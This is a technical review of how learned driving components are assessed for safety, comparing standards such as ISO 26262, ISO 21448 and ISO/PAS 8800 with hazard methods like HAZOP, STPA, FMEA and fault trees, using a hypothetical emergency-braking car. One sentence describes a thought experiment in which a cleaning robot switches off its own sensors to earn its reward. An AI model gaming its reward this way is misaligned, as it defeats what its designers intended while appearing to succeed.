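# Safety assessment of AI in driving: established engineering methods, methods made for machine learning, and the gaps between them

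## Learned driving functions and the two families of methods

Safety assessment of AI in driving means judging whether a vehicle is safe enough for the road when parts of its driving system get their behaviour from training on data. Such a part, usually a neural network, is called a learned component. There are two families of assessment methods. Established methods come from safety engineering, software testing and other fields, and engineers used them before anyone applied them to machine learning. ML-specific methods come from machine learning, mostly from research on neural networks. How much either family can do for a given car depends a good deal on where its learned components are and how they were developed.

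### From sensor to brake

Most automated driving systems are a chain of separate software modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) lists them in order as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw measurements. Perception turns these into a model of the surroundings that shows what objects are there, where they are and which stretches of road are free. Prediction, often treated as the first half of planning, estimates where other road users will go next. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, control converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the actuators carry those out.

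Learned components sit mostly in the middle of the chain. They usually detect objects, track them and predict what other road users will do, and they are increasingly used for planning too. Developers use them mainly because they are more accurate at these tasks than the older hand-written methods, though several simple driver assistance systems still need no AI. A more radical design, the end-to-end model, uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

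The chain appeals to assessors because of its interfaces. If each module passes on data in a fixed form, engineers can check one module against its own specification and later replace it without examining the whole system again. Ullrich and colleagues think this advantage is shrinking. In newer designs, prediction and planning feed into each other, and an analysis of the overall situation determines which parts of the scene perception prioritises. The loop as a whole may then produce bad behaviour even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible. They also compare two scenes in which perception finds much the same free space, so a test of the free-space module alone would pass both. On a motorway, beside a congested lane, the car can reasonably use that space. On a street where a school bus is waiting and school has just let out, even the legal speed may be too fast because children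 may step out from between parked cars.

### How training makes a component

Take a network that detects pedestrians. People first mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images. The network itself is a long sequence of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, often millions of them. A training program feeds in an image, compares the network's output with the human marks and computes a single number, the loss, which grows with the error. It then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection many times over. In symbols, training searches for parameters θ that make

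L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

small. Here x_i is the i-th of N images, y_i the marks on it, f_θ(x_i) the network's output, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between the two.

This is supervised learning, the usual method for perception. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to produce a controller for a self-driving car.

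A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A reviewer of an ordinary program can find the line that handles a case and check whether it is right, but a trained network has no such line. Wäschle and colleagues (2022) point out in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* that every statement about the performance of such a component is therefore statistical, which limits what test results can show. A network that recognises all the traffic signs in a test set may misread a sign outside it.

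### An example car

The discussion below uses a hypothetical car travelling at 50 km/h as an example. A trained neural network processes images from the car's front camera 10 times a second, and the car brakes hard when the network reports a pedestrian. The network has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in any single frame that shows one.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres in a second, or about 1.4 metres per frame. A pedestrian who stays in view for a second appears in ten frames, and the network misses the pedestrian in one of them on average. If the misses are isolated, each one delays braking by about 1.4 metres, which may not matter much. But a network could also have the same 10% miss rate because it never detects one pedestrian in ten and detects the others in every frame, in which case the car does not brake at all for the person it misses.

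### Harm, hazard, fault and failure

Safety engineers use the words harm, hazard and risk in narrow senses. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as the example car failing to brake for a pedestrian. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so rare fatal collisions and frequent minor injuries can both be serious risks.

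A fault is a defect in an element of the system, such as a cracked solder joint or a programmer's mistake. A failure occurs when a fault makes the element stop behaving as intended. A fault can be present for years before it causes a failure.

The example network does not fit this scheme well, because it misses one in ten pedestrian appearances even though its chips work and its code has no errors. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of a function that works as built. Functional insufficiencies are normal in learned components.

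Verification is checking whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking whether a system that meets them is acceptable in its intended use. Suppose the example network is required to "detect at least 90% of pedestrian appearances per frame" and passes verification. If 90% is too low to keep people from being hit, the requirement is wrong, and only validation can reveal that.

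### Automation levels and operating conditions

How many of a system's errors a driver can catch depends on how much of the driving the system does. The common scale for this is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no driving automation. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, under the driver's constant supervision. From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. A level 3 driver may look away but has to take over on request. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, and a level 5 system can do so on any road a human could drive. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes the latest revision as an attempt to make clear that levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. The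 level applies to the feature in use, so it can change during a trip.

The example car has no level because SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its driving automation scale, on the grounds that the system intervenes only briefly and the driver keeps driving throughout. But a pedestrian's life can depend on the network in that car, so the level is a poor guide to whether a learned component deserves scrutiny.

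A system's operational design domain sets where and when it may run. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, follows an older edition of J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence of certain traffic or road features. The term strictly applies to driving automation, but the same questions arise about the speeds, light and weather in which an emergency braking function operates. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the ISO specification for describing these domains, is mainly for levels 3 and 4, since a level 5 domain has no limits. No level 5 system existed in early 2026, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по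 SAE*.

The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for the developer to show that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions of its stated domain, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by some other route to minimum risk. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain may have to narrow it.

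Narrowing the conditions in which a system can operate makes it less useful, as the German level 3 systems showed. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that these worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h until regulators allowed higher speeds. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. BMW is dropping its system from this year's 7 Series facelift, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Hands-free level 2 systems are spreading instead. Liability explains much of the difference, because the manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system is active, whereas the driver is liable when using level 2. Many learned components will therefore reach the road in cars where a human is supposed to catch the system's errors.

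### What the three ISO documents cover

ISO, the international standards federation, has three documents that bear directly on learned components in cars.

According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO 26262 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunctions can come from random hardware failures or from systematic ones such as software faults. The series assumes that the intended function is itself safe.

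ISO 21448 addresses what that assumption leaves out, namely hazards caused by insufficiencies in the system's specification or performance. It applies where safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and algorithms, particularly in emergency intervention systems and automation levels 1 to 5.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the vehicle, chiefly those built by machine learning. It tailors and extends the other two documents, which cover hazard analysis.

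The standards a project needs depend on the function. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, assessed a network that estimates how much charge remains in a car battery. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough because no complex sensor was involved. The paper places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and conventional pre-processing under ISO 26262, even when both belong to the same AI system.

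The example car has a camera, so it needs all three. ISO 26262 applies if a memory fault corrupts the image. If nothing is faulty but the network misses a pedestrian against a low sun, ISO 21448 applies. If the cause is that the training images contained hardly any low sun, ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to specify, check and repair the data set. The boundaries are partly a convention. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. It also lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so the boundaries may change.

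### Where the two families come from

The division into two families comes from a review by Wäschle and colleagues of methods for testing, verifying and validating AI in highly automated driving. They built a database of 14,996 publications in English or German from six journals, three conferences, and a mix of standards, workshops and blogs. A keyword search of the database found just over 55 relevant documents, and the reference lists of those documents added 80 more. They left out ethics and security. They divided the results into "classical" and "new" methods after the searches, to organize them, and they say that other subdivisions might be useful.

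They call a method "classical" if it is a published standard or a concept established in some research field for more than ten years. This group includes ISO 26262 with its fault analyses; Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, which breaks a claim down into evidence, warrants and rebuttals; and UL 4600, a 2020 standard that calls for a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The "new" methods include defences against tiny image changes that fool a classifier, mathematical proofs about networks, and value alignment, which is the effort to make a trained system pursue what its designers meant. They illustrate value alignment with a well-known thought experiment in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own sensors.

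The review is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of definitions. It defines verification and validation in almost the same way, with one concerning "the correct product" and the other "the right product". It also describes failure mode and effects analysis backwards, as a search from an observed effect to its causes, when the technique starts from the ways a component can fail and works forward to the consequences.

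Wäschle and colleagues claim that classical approaches suit SAE levels 1 to 3 and known environments, and that higher levels therefore need new ones. They offer this as a summary, without comparing any method across levels, and some of their own material contradicts it. UL 4600, which they list as classical, is for vehicles that drive without human intervention. Their example of an unknown environment is a lane-keeping assistant that has to cope with changing weather and road markings, a function at the bottom of the SAE scale. Their argument is sound on one point that has little to do with levels, which is that a classical analysis requires knowledge of how a function works inside, and this is hard to get from a neural network. The difficulty applies equally to the example car's brake trigger and to a robotaxi.

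However, the review cites a 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues, who found that a system with learned components could satisfy a large portion of ISO 26262. The unresolved problems included incomplete training data and required techniques that make sense only for conventional programming languages. ISO later took the same approach in ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the older standards and keeps them in force.

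The criterion also classifies some borderline methods oddly. Neuron coverage counts how many of a network's units a set of tests activates. It is classed as classical because it resembles code coverage, an older measure of how much of a program the tests have run, even though it could only have been invented for networks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of the duty of care in traffic, also counts as classical, though it first appeared in 2017 and is not a standard. Toulmin's model and Zeshan Kurd's development process for safety-critical networks appear in both families.

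A cleaner rule, used from here on, is to assign each method to the family in which it was first developed. A measure invented for networks counts as ML-specific even if it imitates an older one, so neuron coverage moves to the ML-specific family. Toulmin's model is an established method wherever it is used, and Kurd's process is ML-specific because it was made for networks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety stays with the established methods because it deals with distances and speeds and would work the same with no network in the car, although its recent origin makes the fit a little awkward.

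Some work falls between the two families whichever rule is used to separate them. Skoglund and colleagues tested their battery network by fault injection, an established technique that hardware engineers use to see how a circuit behaves when a bit is stuck or flipped. They disturbed the network's sensor readings and observed how its estimate of the charge changed. They wanted to measure the network's tolerance of disturbed inputs, which is also the aim of much ML-specific research. They recommend that assessors use both traditional safety tests and AI-specific ones.

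## Hazards at the level of the vehicle

Engineers begin hazard analysis by asking how the whole vehicle could hurt someone, and only then ask which component would be responsible. They can start before the design is detailed. The hazards they find depend partly on how they define a hazard. ISO 26262 includes only sources of harm that come from malfunctioning behaviour. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a wider definition from a method called STPA, in which a hazard is any state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. The paper argues that a car can comply with ISO 26262 and still be unsafe, because hazards also arise when nothing malfunctions.

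The example car may fail to brake because of a corrupted camera image or because of a functional insufficiency in its network. Both cases are hazards under the wider definition, but only the first is under ISO 26262.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation, call the pair a hazardous event, and rate it on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes on each scale. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

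A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Every entry matches the sum of the class numbers, with 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. A lower sum gives QM (quality management), which means the hazard analysis sets no ASIL requirement.

Suppose an electronic fault stops the example car from braking for a pedestrian. A collision at 50 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. City cars constantly drive where people cross the road, so exposure is E4. If nobody involved can be expected to prevent the collision, controllability is C3, and the total of 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 gives ASIL D. A team might argue that the car's driver should be braking anyway and rate controllability C2, which lowers the grade to ASIL C, or C1, which lowers it to ASIL B. The team's judgement about human reactions can therefore change the rating by two grades.

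There is little to judge about controllability when a vehicle has no driver. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues analysed a level 5 vehicle project at the supplier Continental and rated every hazardous event C3, because nobody on board is expected to take over. They rated loss of steering on a motorway, for instance, S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that engineers can estimate exposure for a conventional car from statistics on how people drive, whereas a driverless car's own decisions determine which situations it gets into. Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². This is a clear hazard with a human at the wheel, because the driver expects the car to brake harder. A driverless car that detects the fault can slow down to compensate. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and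 with the faulty brakes it could stop in the same distance from about 35 km/h. How often the car needs full braking therefore depends on its design, and an assessment that takes this frequency as an input risks being circular. Warg and colleagues add that the number of relevant situations is practically unlimited, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete.

They propose starting from outcomes instead. Developers set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightened road users to deaths, and sort all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap. For every consequence class j they must then show that

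Σ_k f_jk < F_j

where f_jk is the frequency with which incidents of type k have consequence j, and F_j is the limit. Hitting a pedestrian below 10 km/h and hitting one above it could be two types. The list of types is complete by construction, which solves one problem with HARA. Engineers still have to work out how the car might exceed a limit, and Warg and colleagues expect them to go on analysing scenarios and failure modes for that purpose. They leave the limits themselves to society and the state of the art.

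### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) originated in the chemical industry in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and picks out attributes such as a flow or a value. The team combines each attribute with a fixed set of guide words to imagine deviations from what the designers intended. For each deviation, it looks for hazards, causes and ways to reduce the risk.

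In the example car, the network's output has the attribute "pedestrian position". Four guide words already produce quite different problems:

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect on the car | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The network reports no position for a pedestrian in the road | The car does not brake | A van hides half of the pedestrian |
| More | The reported distance is 5 metres too long | The car brakes about 0.36 seconds late | The network takes a nearby child for an adult further off |
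| Late | The position is correct but three frames old | The car travels another 4.2 metres before braking | Other software overloads the processor |
| Other than | The network reports a pedestrian where there is none | The car brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind may hit it | A bus carries a life-size picture of a person |

Only the overloaded processor resembles a conventional fault. HAZOP can find the others because it looks for deviations from the design intention, which can occur without a broken part. But the design intention must be sound. If the designers intended the car to pass a waiting school bus at the legal speed, and it does so while estimating every pedestrian's position correctly, analysts applying the guide words will find no deviation.

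### The control loop

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems in which accidents can come from interactions between parts that are all working correctly. Analysts define the accidents and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control loops, look for unsafe control actions, work out how each could happen, and turn the results into safety requirements.

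In the example car, the braking software is the controller. It sends a "brake" command to the actuators, which slow the car. The camera photographs the road ahead, and the network converts each image into pedestrian positions, which the software receives as feedback. The software uses this feedback to maintain its process model, a record of who is in the road and where. The driver is a second controller, with a brake pedal and a direct view of the road.

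Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the four standard kinds of unsafe control action. For "brake" they are:

- The software does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It commands braking when the road is clear and another car is following closely.
- It commands braking too late to stop before the pedestrian, or so early that it surprises the traffic behind.
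- It stops braking before the danger has passed, or continues for too long afterwards.

The fourth can arise, for example, when a pedestrian crosses at dusk. The network detects her in three frames and the car starts to brake. She then passes in front of a dark parked car, and the network misses her in the next three frames. The software treats the empty reports as a clear road, deletes her from its process model and releases the brakes. The car travels more than three metres before she reappears in the feedback.

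The software has followed its specification, and the network has made only a known type of error. To prevent the hazard, the software must not release the brakes merely because the network has failed to detect a pedestrian in a few frames. Engineers can add this requirement to ordinary code without changing the network. STPA is most useful for learned components when it identifies requirements of this kind.

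Some requirements from STPA are less practical. In the Continental project, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues identified 24 kinds of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. One hazard was that the vehicle does not detect a moving obstacle in front of it. One constraint was that the vehicle must receive correct data all the time while driving, which no perception network can meet. STPA also has no step for rating risk, so they graded its hazards with HARA and then used the graded events to look for unsafe control actions.

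### Comparisons on the same braking system

The length of a hazard list may depend more on how finely the analysts divided the hazards than on how much they found. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, using a forward collision avoidance system with automatic braking. One researcher found 22 hazards with STPA, and another found 21 with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from component failures.

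The two lists together contained 30 distinct hazards. Eleven appeared only in the STPA list and eight only in the FMEA list. The other eleven STPA hazards matched thirteen FMEA entries, since some of the STPA hazards were broader. The paper reports 13 shared hazards because it counts the FMEA entries. The STPA analyst recorded causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing messages between components, while FMEA ranked its findings by risk.

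Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods deliver similar results. Each method had only one analyst, and the two analysts had very different professional experience, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the person. However, 19 of the 30 hazards appeared in only one list, which is a good reason to do more than one analysis. When the STPA analyst looked for causes of a missing or wrong object detection signal, he listed failed sensors, malfunctions and communication errors. He did not list a detector that works as built but overlooks someone, even though STPA allows for hazards without failures.

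Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, carried out a broader comparison on an automatic emergency braking system that included HAZOP and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), another recent method for complex systems. They assessed the methods with a model of how people come to accept and use a technology, which tests whether engineers would find a method usable but not whether it finds the hazards that matter. They also discuss combining the methods in practice.

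### Adaptations to learned components

The causes of a network's errors often lie in its development, which an ordinary control diagram leaves out. In their 2022 paper on HAZOP, Qi and colleagues therefore divide the system into three levels: the complete system, the development process of the learned component, and the inside of the network. They call their method HILLS and adapt some of HAZOP's guide words. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, here means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting.

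Their case study was an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detection network to find its dock. At the system level, they applied the guide word "no" to the data flow from the camera and identified the hazard of an erratic trajectory, for which one remedy was an acoustic guidance system. At the development level, they identified low prediction accuracy, which might come from labelling mistakes or missing data. They call this a latent hazard because it can do harm only through the levels above. They also sketch how a network of conditional probabilities could link causes across the levels. The case study shows that the procedure can be carried out, but a car in traffic has to deal with far more road users, so its node list would be longer.

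The 2023 survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues covers 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and none analysed the internals of a component. One of the newest combined STPA with ChatGPT to derive safety requirements for automated vehicles, an early attempt to use a language model for hazard analysis.

Qi and colleagues introduced DeepSTPA to fill the two gaps. It extends the control diagram to include data preparation, training and evaluation, as well as the layers of the network. They tried it on an emergency braking function trained by reinforcement learning, using Sun and Li's STPA results as the baseline. One of the new unsafe control actions they identified is a developer writing an incomplete reward function, so that the program never learns one of its secondary goals. Another is an image filter moving across the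 picture in steps so large that it loses information.

The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as comprehensive in identifying hazards and causes, though slower and more difficult to use than plain STPA, which it rates as partial. The baseline diagram had only sensors, a controller and actuators, so a diagram with more boxes was bound to yield more unsafe actions, as the paper more or less concedes. Some of the resulting requirements, such as artificially varying the training data or balancing exploration against known good actions, are ordinary good practice in machine learning. It is hard to see how an assessor would establish that a developer had done enough of either.

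Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, examine components rated QM in HARA, which is below the lowest safety level, ASIL A. Their example is a level 2 feature that allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. This hazard was rated S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, one short of ASIL A. The stated reason for the QM label was that the driver is responsible for activating the feature safely.

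The team then analysed functional insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 requires. The ratings were again S2 and C2, but because both were above zero, the team had to assess the remaining risk. A cause tree traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software. The team concludes that engineers should analyse every AI perception component under ISO 21448, whatever its ASIL, and also apply ISO/PAS 8800 if they find a hazard. The reasoning is sound, but the team only assumes that the remaining risk in the example is too high. The QM rating also depends on how well drivers recover with their hands off the wheel. If they recover less well than the team supposed, C2 becomes C3 and the same event is rated ASIL A.

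Abbaspour and colleagues derive their requirements from a careful hazard analysis and offer them as a proof of concept, but some of the figures do not fit together. The software must classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, the minimum rate produces 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time instead of one.

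### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that many problems usually attributed to AI come from the open world in which automated vehicles drive. Developers could not foresee every situation a car will meet even if they wrote all of its software by hand.

In one hypothetical case, an automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is continuing in the lane too fast to brake in time. The underlying shortcoming is that the specification does not identify hidden areas as places where pedestrians may be. The first step is to add these areas to the specification and require the vehicle to respond to people who may be in them. If the perception and planning components are learned, the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas.

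If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the example car, which is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits that person at about 20 km/h, even if the network detects the pedestrian instantly and the brakes respond without delay. Reducing the network's miss rate from 10% to zero would not prevent this collision, but driving more slowly past parked cars would. An engineer could reach that conclusion without knowing that the car uses a network.

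But some of the difficulty does come from learned components, as Nolte and colleagues also explain. A network can't be reviewed line by line, and the non-linearity that makes it so capable also means that a slight change in input can produce a large change in output. Hand-written software can have abrupt thresholds too, but an engineer can find them in the code and test on both sides, whereas nobody knows in advance where to look for them in a network.

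The position paper by Nolte and colleagues uses an invented case, so it cannot show what share of real hazards comes from each type of cause. Their practical advice does not depend on those shares. They recommend analysing the vehicle's behaviour first, without regard to technology, and only then dividing the causes among faults, sensor limits and learned components. This would spare a team from doing three separate hazard analyses for three ISO documents. It would also identify the hazard of the hidden pedestrian before the team worked on improving the detector.

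### Why the analyses give no miss rate

HARA, HAZOP and STPA are good at finding hazards that an analyst can derive from a description of what the parts do and how they are connected, such as missing or late commands, braking on a clear road, two controllers with different information about the situation, or a car driving too fast for what its sensors can detect. They have little to work with for a pedestrian detector, because its description is only that it takes in images and outputs positions.

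Suppose a supplier replaces the example network with one that misses one pedestrian appearance in 100,000. The HAZOP table, the STPA diagram and the ASIL all stay the same. The table still lists "no position" because that deviation is still possible. The ASIL depends on the severity of a collision, the time the car spends among pedestrians and the chance that someone intervenes, none of which depends on the network's accuracy. The three methods neither use nor produce a miss rate, so it has to be measured on the network itself.

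The analyses are also poor at identifying the images on which the network will fail. A HAZOP team can suggest low sun, dark clothing or a half-hidden child, but these make a pedestrian hard for people to see. A network may cope with all of them and still miss someone in plain daylight because of a detail that nobody on the team would notice. DeepSTPA has the same limitation even though it examines the network's layers, because knowing that a filter discards information does not reveal which pedestrians the network will miss as a result.

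Hazard analysis can, however, identify which errors are worth measuring. In the dusk scenario, three misses in a row after braking has begun are much more dangerous than three misses scattered over a minute.

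## Failure modes and causes inside a learned component

Hazard analysis can establish that missing a pedestrian is dangerous, but engineers also need to know how the component comes to miss one. They have two standard techniques for this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways a part can fail and works up to the consequences for the vehicle. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an accident and works down to the failures that could cause it. Both work best when the analyst can divide the component into smaller parts, at least on paper.

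### Rating failures from the part upwards

FMEA began with the US military in 1949, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), and Ford later adapted it for cars. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the usual steps. A team lists the functions of a part and the ways each function can go wrong, which are its failure modes. For each one, the team rates the severity of the effect from 1 to 10, looks for the cause, and rates how often it occurs on the same scale. A third rating covers detection, the chance that some check will catch the failure. The product of the three is the risk priority number,

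RPN = S × O × D

and the team deals with the highest numbers first. On the usual detection scale, 10 means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round, which would rank an obvious failure above a hidden one.

Suppose the example car's camera connector can work loose. If it does, the car can't brake for pedestrians, so severity is 10. The supplier's repair records show that this is rare, so occurrence is 2. Detection is 1 because the images stop arriving and the software detects this at once. The RPN is 20. FMEA suits cameras well, and *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses it to analyze how their failures affect a self-driving car.

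### One row for a missed pedestrian

The same team now tries to fill in a row for the network behind the camera.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Report every pedestrian in the car's path | Design of the braking function |
| Failure mode | The network does not report a pedestrian who is in view | The guide word "no" in HAZOP |
| Effect | The car does not brake | Logic of the braking software |
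| Severity | 10 | A collision at 50 km/h can kill |
| Cause | Unsuitable parameters after training on unsuitable data | A guess that fits any miss |
| Occurrence | Anywhere from 1 to 10 | Depends on how the misses are distributed |
| Detection | 10 | The network gives no warning |
| RPN | Anywhere from 100 to 1,000 | 10 × O × 10 |

The occurrence rating depends on how often the network misses a pedestrian in all ten frames of a one-second appearance, which the per-frame miss rate alone doesn't determine. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) has an occurrence scale that runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. At a 10% per-frame miss rate, independent misses would cover all ten frames once in ten billion appearances, which belongs in the best class. If the misses all fall on the same one pedestrian in ten, the network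 misses all ten frames in 10% of appearances, which belongs in the worst class.

The standards do not fill this gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that engineers have not done this for level 3 systems.

The detection rating is bad because a network that overlooks someone still delivers a normal-looking output with one person missing, whereas a loose connector interrupts the images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes this as silent failure. The network cannot improve the rating on its own, but a second sensor or a separate monitor could.

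The cause is the hardest field to fill in. The medical paper reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. If the hardware works, that leaves only the network or the image, which the team already knew. The network has no single defective parameter that the team could find the way a mechanic finds a bent pin in a connector. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, count this black-box character among the most notorious obstacles to meeting existing safety standards.

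### FMEA without opening the network

Engineers can still apply FMEA to the network's outputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does this for traffic signs, ranking the possible misreadings by risk. A car that reads a 60 km/h limit as 120 may speed dangerously, while the reverse error would slow it down, which is usually less serious. A classifier with 40 kinds of sign can mistake one for another in 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways, so a team can list them all and focus on the worst.

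The list of output errors can therefore be complete, which is unusual in safety analysis. Their effects are harder to list because they depend on the scene. For example, missing a pedestrian on the far pavement may have no effect. According to the 2018 paper on the unmanned vehicle, this is the main difficulty, because analysts of a driverless vehicle would need a complete or at least representative set of scenes in which to examine the effects.

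Engineers can also apply FMEA to the process that produced the network. Factories have long used process FMEA, and data collection and labelling resemble a production line. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for checking collection, annotation and validation. In one of the paper's test cases, only 9,500 of a data set's 11,000 images have annotations, so the data set fails a requirement that every image be annotated. If the example car's network were trained on the unannotated images, it would learn to treat the unmarked pedestrians in them as background.

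FMEA is easier to apply to labelling, because labelling has steps that someone can inspect, and an auditor can check 1,000 labels and count the wrong ones. But the team can't fill in the effect column, because nobody can calculate from a 2% rate of missing labels how many more pedestrians the network will overlook, or which ones. To find out, the team would have to train the network with and without the defect and compare the results.

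### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree for the example car could start from a collision with a pedestrian for whom neither the system nor the driver brakes. An AND gate sits below this event because both have to fail. The system fails if the camera fails (C), the network misses the pedestrian (N) or the brake hydraulics fail (H), so these three feed an OR gate. The driver's side has an OR gate too, for a driver who does not react (D) or the same failed hydraulics. In logical terms,

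collision = (C or N or H) and (D or H) = H or (C and D) or (N and D)

Each of the three terms at the end is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is enough to cause the accident, but only if all of them occur. Hydraulic failure is a cut set on its own, so a single failure can defeat both the system and the driver.

The tree is less informative about the network. An analyst can divide C into failures of its parts, such as a cracked lens, a loose connector or a dead chip, and look up how often each occurs. N has no such parts, so analysts usually divide it by circumstance instead, combining a triggering condition, such as low sun, with a weakness of the network in that condition. An AND gate then implies that the network misses everyone when both are present, but in practice it misses only some people.

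*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback of the simplification with a perception system that has two redundant sensors. In the fault tree, the first sensor can miss small or heavily hidden objects, and the second can miss distant objects in dense traffic. The system misses an object only if both sensors do. Every cut set includes dense traffic and long distance, so according to the tree, removing dense traffic would eliminate all misses.

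They then model the same system as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities at each point. Unlike the fault tree, the network can represent a cause that makes an effect more likely without making it certain. For example, the second sensor misses 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic and 0.24% in light traffic. The network can also represent conditions that influence one another, as when dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor, whereas FTA treats the basic events as independent. In the network, removing dense traffic makes misses about 3.6 times rarer, which helps but is far from eliminating them.

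In this model, the closest equivalent to a cut set is a pair of conditions that together raise the chance of a miss much more than either does alone. A miss is about 32 times as likely with heavy occlusion in dense traffic as with no occlusion in light traffic. Gansch and colleagues did not take the data from a real perception system, so this figure only illustrates the method.

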